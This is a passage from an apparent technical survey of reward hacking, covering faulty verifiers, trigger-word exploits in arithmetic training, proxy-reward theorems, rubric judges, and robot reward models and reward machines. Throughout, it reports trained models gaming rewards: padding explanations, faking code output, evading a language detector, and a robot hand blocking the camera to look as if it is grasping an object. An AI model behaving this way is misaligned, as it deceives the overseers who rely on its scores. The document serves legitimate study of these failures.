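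Under this equation, the share of correct attempts changes at the rate s(1 − s)J, which is the covariance from before, with J measured on the policy's current attempts. The 2009 claim is therefore right about the next step of training, in which true reward rises if the proxy currently correlates with it. The claim may not hold for later steps, because training changes the mixture of behaviours on which the correlation depends.

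This exploit's advantage comes from the verifier's false negatives, which look harmless. If the verifier accepted all correct work, the exploit would have no advantage over correct behaviour, and the success rate would settle at about 95%. If the verifier accepted the exploit 85% of the time, less often than it accepts correct work, the exploit would die out. If the exploit started at one attempt in 10,000, it would still come to dominate, but it would not overtake correct behaviour until about t = 76.

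In real training, a run with a limited number of samples may never produce a very rare exploit. Under the softmax policy of the email example, the probability of a rare behaviour also grows more slowly than it does here.

### Trigger words in arithmetic answers

Egashira and colleagues produced similar failures in language models. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the true reward. Both models' success rates rose from roughly 20% to about 90% with an accurate verifier. The researchers then altered the verifier so that it also accepted any answer containing a chosen word.

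When the word was "Certainly", the models began their answers with it and still reasoned mostly correctly, but their accuracy stopped improving early. When the word was "python", they wrote Python-like code and made up its output, and accuracy collapsed. In Gupta and Joshi's results, final accuracy was 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% with an accurate verifier. The models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

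Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by what they call conditional advantage, which is how far the true reward of answers containing the trigger lies, on average, above or below that of other answers to the same question. Common triggers led to a plateau when this value was positive and to collapse when it was negative, because the verifier was then rewarding a habit that went with wrong answers. Rare triggers with a negative value mostly faded before they did any damage, a milder result than in the growth example.

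The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well training would go. In one test, the verifier accepted any answer within a certain margin of the right one, and accuracy plateaued. Egashira and colleagues then halved the margin by accepting errors on one side only. This verifier made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, apparently because it pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

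Systematic false negatives were much less harmful. One verifier rejected every answer in English, and at first nearly all the correct answers were in English. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model padded its answers with repeated English words that caused the language detector to misclassify them. Both then learned arithmetic, after a delay.

### Rewards that leave out part of what matters

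A reward function can also do harm through what it omits, even if it perfectly measures everything it covers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point, increasing one reduces another. A robot maximizes a reward that covers only some of the attributes.

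The theorem has two conditions. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded (compact) set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. One way to meet this condition is through diminishing returns, where each further unit of an attribute adds less benefit relative to its cost. The proof for that case also requires that total benefit and total cost each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and that the cost of a unit never approach zero. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have enough room to fall.

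Under these conditions, the robot eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the designer included. The first condition is also necessary. Without it, the robot can push at least one incomplete reward to its limit while the person's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. Optimizing a reward for revenue and engagement alone brings those two to about 7.1 each and the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1. In the simulation, true utility rises at first and then falls. The loss is limited in this example because the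 neglected attributes end at zero, and it could be unlimited only if they could fall much further.

The model's key assumption is that the parts of the goal compete for resources. In computer tasks the scarce resource is often effort, as in the browser article, where skipping the check box saved a click. If an agent can protect a hidden part of the goal without using scarce resources, the theorem gives no reason to expect that training will sacrifice that part.

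Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that an incomplete reward can be safe for a while. If the robot wastes no resources and the reward covers the attributes that matter most at the moment, small improvements in the reward also improve utility. The person then has to revise the reward before the robot changes the state too much, and to do that they need some way to observe the attributes the reward leaves out.

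### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe however hard an agent optimizes it. They call a proxy hackable, relative to a set of policies, if some change from a policy π to a policy π′ raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward:

V_proxy(π) < V_proxy(π′) and V_true(π) > V_true(π′)

Here V is the expected total reward. One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot either always or never cleans each room, because no plan can then score higher than another while cleaning fewer rooms.

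The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can randomize which rooms it cleans. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 2. If the robot instead always cleans the attic, never cleans the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom one time in ten, both rewards average 1.1, so the proxy reward rises slightly while the true reward falls by nearly half.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general in settings with finitely many states and actions, where the reward for each step depends on the state and action. If the agent may use any random policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not help. If the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, however, some useful unhackable pair of rewards always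 exists. The result for random policies is more relevant to language models, because a language model's policy consists of probabilities that training can adjust by small amounts.

The result about random errors is consistent with this theorem because it falls under the theorem's exception. When errors are random, a policy's expected proxy reward is the false positive rate plus J times its success rate, so if J is positive, the proxy ranks every policy as the true reward does. The errors caused by a mail log that omits recipients are not random, so that proxy may rank policies differently from the true reward.

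But the theorem proves only that a harmful change exists, and training may never make it. In 2024, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the one before training, and calls such a proxy hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. By this definition, the reward for the attic and bedroom can count as not hackable. A robot that cleans each room half the time cleans 1.5 rooms on average, while one that maximizes the proxy cleans at least two. The verifier in the growth example is hackable, since the success rate eventually drops from 20% to almost nothing.

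### Seven faulty verifiers and an exact true reward

The theorems do not predict how much harm a particular flaw will do. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures this on a task whose true reward a program can compute exactly. A language model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. These give 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for the program to find every minimal set of features that suffices for the decision. The true reward is high when the explanation cites the features that mattered and leaves out the rest.

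Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each of seven faulty verifiers, while the exact program scored the same attempts in the background. Before this training, the model had a true reward of 0.731 on policies held out for testing. Where the table gives two results for a setting, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | Flaw | True reward after training |
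|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Checks that the cited features are enough, and ignores extra ones | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Rewards relevant features, and ignores extra ones | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision, and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Noisy reading, 5% | Misreads each feature as cited or not, with this probability | 0.821 |
| Noisy reading, 15% | The same | 0.678, 0.648 |
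| Noisy reading, 30% | The same | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one rule of the access policy | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Relies on a model to find the cited features | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier led to clear reward hacking. In the first run, the verifier's score on the test policies reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three had determined the outcome. The recall-only verifier, which scores too leniently for a different reason, had the same effect.

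The outcome-only verifier failed because the model already stated the decision correctly almost every time. GRPO-style training provides no learning signal when every attempt at a task scores 1, which happened in 137 of the 150 steps. The true reward ended near its starting point, although in one later replication a run with the outcome-only verifier lost about as much true reward as one with the sufficiency verifier.

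Coarse categories, an outdated policy and the language-model judge did little or no harm. The outdated policy scored the model's explanations far too low but still ranked them in nearly the right order, and this kind of training mostly uses the order. Arunkumar and colleagues could estimate the harm in advance by computing how often each verifier scored the worse of two prepared explanations higher. The rate was 3% for one version of the coarse categories, 21% for sufficiency and 50% for outcome only.

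The results with noisy verifiers are harder to reconcile with the idea that random errors only slow learning, because the true reward fell below its starting value at noise levels of 15% and 30%. One reason may be that the noise affected individual features rather than whole attempts. With ten features and a 15% chance of misreading each, about 80% of attempts contain at least one error. The training setup also mattered. At the same noise level, an earlier version that didn't limit the size of its updates collapsed to 0.083.

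The direction of the main result is more reliable than its size. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment with other software, models and settings, training lowered true reward relative to the exact verifier in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven. But the reduction was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and they could not explain the difference.

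### Rubrics scored by a weak and a strong judge

No program can compute the true reward for open-ended questions, so developers often use rubrics, which list weighted criteria for each question. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with two different judges. They used a panel of three stronger models that took no part in training as a stand-in for the true reward.

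Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria, according to the panel's majority vote, and the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly credited 4.8%. At regular checkpoints, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected, weighting the criteria by importance. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

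Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, only implied what it required, or made a related point instead. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the other judge was still improving at the end.

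Using a better judge did not fix the rubric itself. Gupta and Joshi report that judges with the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong judge, but judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model improved mostly in completeness, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness got worse. This resembles the case in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, because the rubrics mainly rewarded the presence of particular content and left out much of what makes an answer good. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation correlational. The judges without a rubric are also language models with their own preferences.

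### Why some studies find noisy verifiers tolerable

In other experiments, imperfect verifiers appear almost harmless. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and corrupted the results of the unit tests. With noise rates of up to 20%, the average score late in training was within one percentage point of the 0.890 reached with accurate tests, and at 30% it was about two points below that baseline. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20% noise, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

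Plesner and colleagues used an especially mild kind of noise in their main experiments. With probability p, they reversed every test result for all the attempts at a problem in that step. This reverses every comparison between the attempts, so the expected signal is 1 − 2p times the correct one, which is also the value of J when both error rates are p. They redrew the noise each time a problem came up, so the model had no pattern to learn. When they reversed individual attempts or test results instead, a noise rate of 10% lowered the best score from 0.900 to about 0.86. They state that these controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

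One verifier in the same paper may have had errors that the trained model could exploit. When a language model with 4 billion parameters judged solutions by predicting the test results instead of running the tests, the trained model's score peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, even as the judge's rewards rose. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the score reached 0.871. Plesner and colleagues did only one training run per judge and did not establish how the model was gaining the extra reward.

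Gupta and Joshi's survey explains most of the apparent conflict between studies by the kind of reward error each one used. Studies that find noise tolerable mostly flip rewards at random. In one, by Lv and colleagues, a model trained with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without noise. Zhu and Kang, who found noisy data destructive, used the model's own wrong answers as the answer key, which favours particular mistakes. Systematic errors that the policy cannot exploit fall between these two in the harm they do, and some do no measurable damage. For example, a set of leaky software tests raised the training reward without affecting accuracy on new problems.

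Accounts based on J find it hard to explain why training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, for which J is zero, raised its score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Some researchers think the training method amplified useful habits the model already had, while others suspect the model had seen the test problems before. Either way, a higher benchmark score is weak evidence that the reward function was informative.

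The results on random noise give limited reassurance to a designer who cannot see the whole goal, because a missing piece of information tends to cause the same mistake every time. Gupta and Joshi point out that there is not yet a general theory of how GRPO behaves when a policy can exploit such mistakes. A designer can more usefully ask whether the reward accepts some wrong behaviour more often than correct work, and whether the agent is likely to find that behaviour.

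An occasional accurate check can also help a lot. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with an accurate one at every tenth step, the runs that had reached a plateau mostly recovered. To prevent the collapse, they had to use the accurate verifier at every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

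## A robot hand judged through a camera

A reward function for a robot hand often relies only on camera images, which can hide depth, force and anything behind the hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to be holding it. Human raters watching the video preferred this behaviour, and training reinforced it.

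### How comparisons of clips become a reward

OpenAI had developed the training method with researchers at DeepMind. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks that people can recognize but cannot easily program or demonstrate. Scoring every attempt by hand would have taken far too long, so they trained a neural network to predict human judgements. Three processes run at the same time:

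1. The agent acts, and training adjusts its policy to increase the predicted reward.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The network, called the reward predictor, is refitted to all the comparisons collected so far.

The predictor gives every step of a clip a score. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is:

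P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Chess ratings use a similar formula to predict who will win a game. With totals of 2 and 1, the probability that a rater prefers the option with the higher total is 73%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers it to 71%. Fitting the predictor means choosing the scores that make the recorded answers as probable as possible.

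With 700 human comparisons per task, this method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Teaching a simulated robot to do backflips took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, the predictor captured just part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies never ended. Raters who keep watching can mark down such behaviour, but only if they can see what is wrong with it.

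### Why a near miss looked like a grasp

A camera image is flat. If the camera looks along the z axis, a point at (x, y, z) appears at this position in the image:

(f · x/z, f · y/z)

Here f is a constant that depends on the lens. The points (1, 1, 10) and (2, 2, 20) therefore appear in the same place, although one is twice as far away. A hand in front of an object can cover the same part of the picture as a hand around it. The nearer hand looks larger, but a rater who watches for a second or two may have nothing to compare it with.

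Suppose a rater judges a real grasp and a fake one to be equal. The reward predictor fits this answer best when it gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. That requires R₁ = R₂, so the comparison trains the predictor to reward both clips equally. Holding a hand in front of the camera is presumably also easier to learn than gripping something.

Giving the predictor more information might not have helped. In the 2017 paper's simulated robotics tasks, the predictor scored the simulator's observations and the robot's actions, while the raters watched video. Even a predictor given the exact position of every object would have learned from people who were judging a flat image.

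OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. It reported that this dealt with the problem but gave no figures. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques, or twisting forces at the joints, from the standard robotics tasks because raters cannot see torque directly.

### Photographs of the finished task

A success classifier can replace most of the human judgements. The designer collects images of the finished task and of failures, trains a neural network to distinguish them, and uses its predicted probability of success as the reward. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, use the logarithm of this probability:

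r(s) = log p(success | s)

Here s is the camera image. The reward is about −4.6 when the probability is 1%, −0.7 when it is 50%, and 0 when it is 100%. The robot can therefore get a higher reward for getting closer to the goal, if the probability rises gradually.

If the classifier stays fixed, training tends to push the policy towards images that the classifier wrongly accepts:

1. The classifier learns from a limited set of successes and failures. The failures might come from a robot moving at random.
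2. It also assigns a probability to every other possible image. For images unlike those in the training set, this number can be badly wrong, and some failures get a high probability of success.
3. While exploring, the robot sometimes produces one of these images. It receives a high reward, so the actions that led there become more likely.
4. The robot now explores around that image and may find others with even higher scores.
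5. Nobody adds the new images to the classifier's training set, so their scores stay high and the policy keeps returning to them.

Singh and colleagues note that a designer could prevent this in advance only by supplying failures from the whole range of possible states.

### Using the policy's own states as failures

In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) proposed VICE, which takes its failure examples from the policy's own behaviour. In each round, the robot acts, and the classifier trains with the designer's goal examples as successes and the robot's recent states as failures. The policy then trains on the updated scores. If the robot starts to produce a misleading image repeatedly, that image soon appears often among the failures, and its score falls.

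This might seem to penalize real success too, because a successful robot adds correct images to the failures. But correct images also appear among the goal examples. With equal numbers of examples from both sources, the best possible classifier gives an image s this probability of success:

g(s) / (g(s) + q(s))

Here g(s) is how common the image is among the goal examples, and q(s) is how common it is among the robot's states. The classifier assigns a probability of zero to a misleading image that never occurs among the goal examples and one half to a correct image that is equally common in both sets, so the robot still has a reason to produce the correct image. VICE also includes the policy's action probabilities in the classifier's formula, which in theory lets the reward converge to the log-probability of success.

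However, the method works only if false success looks different from real success. If a hand in front of an object produces the same image as a grasp, the two have the same g(s) and q(s), and no number of extra failures can separate them.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier in simulation. A four-legged robot that started 3 metres from its goal ended 2.71 metres away with the fixed classifier and 0.64 metres away with VICE. An arm pushing an object left it 0.25 from the goal with the fixed classifier and 0.09 with VICE. Training with the true reward, which was 1 inside the goal region and 0 outside it, gave worse results than VICE on both tasks, probably because the reward stayed at 0 until the robot or object reached the goal region.

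Singh and colleagues adapted VICE for a real robot arm and added user feedback during training. At regular intervals, their program showed the user the recent image with the highest predicted probability of success, and the user labeled it as a success or a failure. Only images with high scores can be false positives, so these were the most useful to check. The robot started with 80 goal images per task and trained for one and a half to four hours. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

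| Task | Questions asked | Fixed classifier | Questions only | Policy's states as failures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Singh and colleagues also tried rewarding the robot for moving its gripper to the right position in the cloth task. The robot moved its gripper there in a straight line, without draping the cloth over the box. This reward function had no information about the cloth, which the camera images showed.

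### Vision-language models as robot judges

A success classifier needs new examples for every task. Vision-language models, which take images and text, can in principle judge any task from a video and a written instruction, but without special training they often accept failures. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained an agent on a nut-assembly task with rewards from such a model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a small model accepted too many failures when it answered yes or no. Accepting an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the false positives among 40 hand-labelled attempts.

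*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,831 real-robot examples with human-verified scores from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Large collections of robot videos contain few failures, so the researchers created some for training by pairing a successful video with a different instruction or cutting it off before the robot had finished. Their own model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest average error, at 0.67 points, compared with 0.91 for Google's robotics model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

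They then used these two models and a human judge to train a real robot arm. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

Rewarding progress can also lead a robot to stall. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a model's estimate of progress, Φ, which runs from 0 to 1. An obvious reward is the increase in progress at each step, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is similar to the distance reward that Misra and colleagues used for moving blocks. But most training methods discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ slightly below 1 for each step of delay. The discounted total is then:

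−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) · (Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …)

The robot therefore keeps earning reward while it stays in a nearly finished state, which reduces its incentive to risk the last step. Changing the reward to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) makes the terms in brackets cancel, so only a separate reward for completion affects which policy is best. Without this correction, average success on three real-robot tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, and the robot tended to stop at states that were merely good enough.

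### Opening the wrong drawer

A reward model can look accurate on average and still reward a particular mistake. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CriticHack*, using the reward model from *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026). Robometer estimates progress and success from video, and also learned to predict which of two videos better completes a task. Its training data included over a million trajectories, many of them failures.

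The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Before training, it succeeded in 17.2% of simulated attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained the robot with different rewards.

| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator's check of the middle drawer | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

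The effect carried over to a real robot. Over 120 trials per reward, policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for those trained with the simulator's check and 8.3% before training.

The success rate and the usual accuracy measure both made the reward look better than it was. Among attempts from before training, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved opening the wrong drawer. The overall figure was high because in most failures the robot made little progress with any drawer, and those were easy to recognize.

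Robometer's recommended training recipe ends an attempt once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related drawer experiment, this threshold accepted 89% of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of the successes.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a rule like the one in the growth example, where a behaviour becomes more common if it scores above average. Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Successes scored slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures, but both were above average, so both became more common and other failures became less common.

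A designer can use this rule to spot a problem before training starts. It requires labels for a few hundred attempts by the initial policy, compared with 5,040 attempts in a single training run. It correctly predicted the outcome in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they made seven of those predictions in advance. In a block-stacking task, they correctly predicted which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong block. The rate of stacking the wrong block rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

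When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its scores apparently did not account for which drawer the instruction named. Unlike in the example of the hand in front of the camera, the mistake was visible in the video.

To fix this, they used the simulator to return every object that the instruction did not mention to its starting position after each attempt. They then rendered the images again and gave those to Robometer. The new images no longer showed that the robot had opened the wrong drawer. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points. The method needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can move individual objects, so a designer cannot apply it directly to video from a real robot.

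### Extra cameras and touch sensors

When a hand hides a block from one camera, another camera may still show it. Tan and colleagues asked their model to classify 180 real attempts at stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk as successful, partly successful or failed. It was right on 83.9% of them with a single view and 92.8% with several. Two earlier single-view models scored below 40%, which Tan and colleagues blame on hidden objects. But their own model did far better with a single view, so most of the gap between it and the earlier models must have another cause.

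An extra camera does not always help. In *MVR* (2026), adding a wrist camera to the outside views improved some simulated tasks that depend on contact, such as unplugging a peg, but average success across all ten tasks was 0.51 with the wrist camera and 0.54 without it.

Even several cameras may not show how firmly a hand is gripping. As *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026) points out, a robot hand around a cup can look the same from a distance whether it is holding the cup firmly, touching it lightly or not touching it at all. *TaRL* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) therefore built a reward from touch. Sensors on a gripper's two fingers measured how their surfaces deformed, and a model learned to estimate progress from these measurements. In one gear-assembly attempt, a camera-based reward stopped rising once the gripper reached the gear, but the touch-based reward kept rising until the task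 was complete.

On a real robot, adding the touch reward raised success at picking up a cube from 37% to 97%. The robot without it learned only from human labels for completed attempts, so some of the gain may have come from more frequent feedback rather than from touch. A simulated nut-threading task provides better evidence of touch's effect, because the robot already received rewards for reaching, lifting and moving the nut. Adding touch raised success from 34% to 56%. A hand-written reward that used touch only to detect a grasp did less well, since it could not distinguish good from bad behaviour after the robot grasped the nut.

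### Reward code written by language models

In a simulator, a reward function can use the exact position of every object instead of camera images. Eureka, a system from 2023, has a language model write several versions of the reward code, trains a policy on each, and revises the code according to numerical results such as the success rate. For this to work, someone must already have defined success in quantities that a program can read. Liang and colleagues note that such information is often unavailable on real robots. Even in a simulator, the definition may leave out part of the instruction. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid that had to push a package gently to a target. Trained with Eureka's reward, it threw the package there, which met the success condition. The paper's system adds a vision-language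 model that watches videos of the trained policy and describes what went wrong before the code is revised. On four humanoid tasks, its policies followed the instructions better than Eureka's, with a similar success rate. But another vision-language model scored how well they followed instructions by watching videos, so this result also depends on what a camera can show.

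## An office robot whose sensors miss or misread events

Extra cameras and touch sensors can reveal what is hidden now, but not an earlier event that left no trace. Researchers often study this problem in OfficeWorld, a simulated office where a robot moves one square at a time on a grid 12 squares wide and 9 high. In its simplest task, the robot must visit a coffee machine and then the office, and it fails if it steps on a forbidden square. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses this task as its main example.

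As in the earlier task of fetching a key before a treasure, the state contains only the robot's position. Suppose the robot starts at square (4, 6), with a coffee machine to its left at (3, 6) and the office two squares down at (4, 4). In one run it steps left, steps back and walks down to the office, and in another it walks straight down. Both runs end with the same move from the same square, so no reward based on that move alone can match the true reward, which is 1 for the first run and 0 for the second.

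A separate reward for visiting the coffee machine would not solve this, because the robot could collect that reward repeatedly by stepping back and forth. A history-based reward can differ between the two runs, but the robot also needs a memory so that, on its way to the office, it can continue if it has coffee and turn back if it does not.

### The reward machine

A reward machine supplies this memory to both the reward function and the robot. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018. It is a small automaton with four parts:

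- **States**, which record progress. They include a starting state, an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure.
- **Events**, such as "coffee" and "office", which a detector reports after each move.
- **A transition function**, δᵤ(u, L), which gives the next machine state when the machine is in state u and the detector reports the set of events L.
- **A reward function**, δᵣ(u, u′), which gives the reward for going from machine state u to u′.

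The coffee task needs four states: "no coffee yet", "coffee collected", "delivered" and "failed". A coffee event takes the machine from "no coffee yet" to "coffee collected", with no reward. An office event then takes it to "delivered" and gives a reward of 1. In "no coffee yet", an office event by itself changes nothing. A forbidden square takes the machine to "failed" and gives a reward of −1. A direct transition from "no coffee yet" to "delivered" covers the case where the detector reports coffee and office on the same move.

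| Run | Square reached | Event | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With coffee | (3, 6) | coffee | coffee collected | 0 |
| | (4, 6) | none | coffee collected | 0 |
| | (4, 5) | none | coffee collected | 0 |
| | (4, 4) | office | delivered | 1 |
| Without coffee | (4, 5) | none | no coffee yet | 0 |
| | (4, 4) | office | no coffee yet | 0 |

The robot's position and the reward machine's state together contain everything the reward depends on, so ordinary reinforcement learning works on the pair. Because a reward machine has finite memory, it can check that the robot fetched coffee before mail, but not that it delivered as many cups as it collected if the number of cups is unlimited.

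### One missed event and one false event

If the robot visits the coffee machine but the detector misses the visit, the reward machine stays in the state "no coffee yet", and delivering the coffee earns 0. Later visits to the office also earn 0 until the detector registers a coffee event.

Suppose the detector reports coffee while the robot is in an empty corridor. The machine moves to "coffee collected", and the robot gets a reward of 1 for arriving at the office without coffee. The machine cannot correct the mistake because it has no transition back to "no coffee yet".

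A reward machine computes each state from the previous one, so an error in one state carries forward to later ones, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*. If the reward depended only on the robot's current position, one misreading would make the reward wrong for only one move.

False events can be common even with a good sensor. In an example from Parac and colleagues, a sensor detects 99% of visits to a coffee machine and stays silent 99% of the time elsewhere. Only 2 of the 108 squares have a coffee machine. If the robot is equally likely to be on any square, the probability that a reported coffee event is real is:

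(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

If the errors are independent, a robot that makes 100 moves away from the coffee machines has a 63% chance of triggering at least one false event.

As with other verifiers, false events do the most damage when the robot can learn to trigger them. This could happen, for example, if the sensor always wrongly reports coffee on a square closer than the coffee machine.

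### Keeping a probability for each machine state

One remedy is to stop treating each detection as a fact. The program keeps a probability p(u) for every machine state u and updates it after each move:

p_new(u) = Σ p(u′) · P(L), summed over all u′ and L for which δᵤ(u′, L) = u

The program calculates the probability of u by adding up the probabilities of every combination of a state the machine might have been in and a set of events that might have just occurred that leads to u. The reward is the increase in the probability of "delivered" minus the increase in the probability of "failed".

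When the 99% sensor reports coffee, the probability of "coffee collected" rises from almost 0 to 0.65. If the office detector is reliable, the robot then earns 0.65 for arriving at the office, whether or not it has coffee. The remedy helps less when the sensor misses an event. If the robot collects coffee but the sensor doesn't report it, the probability of "coffee collected" is only 0.0002, so the robot would earn almost nothing for a real delivery.

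The update also treats each reading as new evidence. A robot that walks into a wall beside the coffee machine stays on the same square. Parac and colleagues calculate that three identical readings there raise the probability of "coffee collected" from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96. If the readings share the same cause, the repeats add no information. A robot rewarded in this way could raise its reward by staying wherever the sensor gives false reports.

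The update also cannot use later evidence that an event never happened. If the robot finds its tray empty, the probability of "coffee collected" should fall to zero. But the machine can move from that state only to "delivered" or "failed", so the update cannot move the probability back. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result for partially observed environments. They propose predicting the machine state directly from the whole history, for example with a neural network with memory.

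### What robots did with each kind of memory

Li and colleagues compared three kinds of memory: a single best guess of the machine state, the probability update above, and direct prediction from the history. In one task, a robot had to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but could not reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. In another, it had to drive through a junction, fetch a package and return home, using only a forward-facing camera. In a third, it had to make sure three kitchen chores were done before leaving the house.

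| Memory | Gold mine | Traffic light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | Dug up pyrite nearby and went to the depot | Reversed through the junction, even on red | Did the chores |
| Probability update | Dug repeatedly in the same place | Waited for green | Wandered outside the kitchen |
| Direct prediction | Dug in several places | Waited for green | Did the chores |

With the best-guess memory, the mining robot gave a square of pyrite a 60% probability of being gold, dug there, and then acted as if it had gold. The driving robot could not see the light while reversing, and the light was red less than half the time, so its best guess was always that it had not broken the rule.

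The probability update failed in the kitchen because it reapplied, at every step, the one-in-three chance that each chore was already done. After t steps outside the kitchen, it put the probability that a chore had been done at 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. This reaches 98% after ten steps, before the robot has looked inside.

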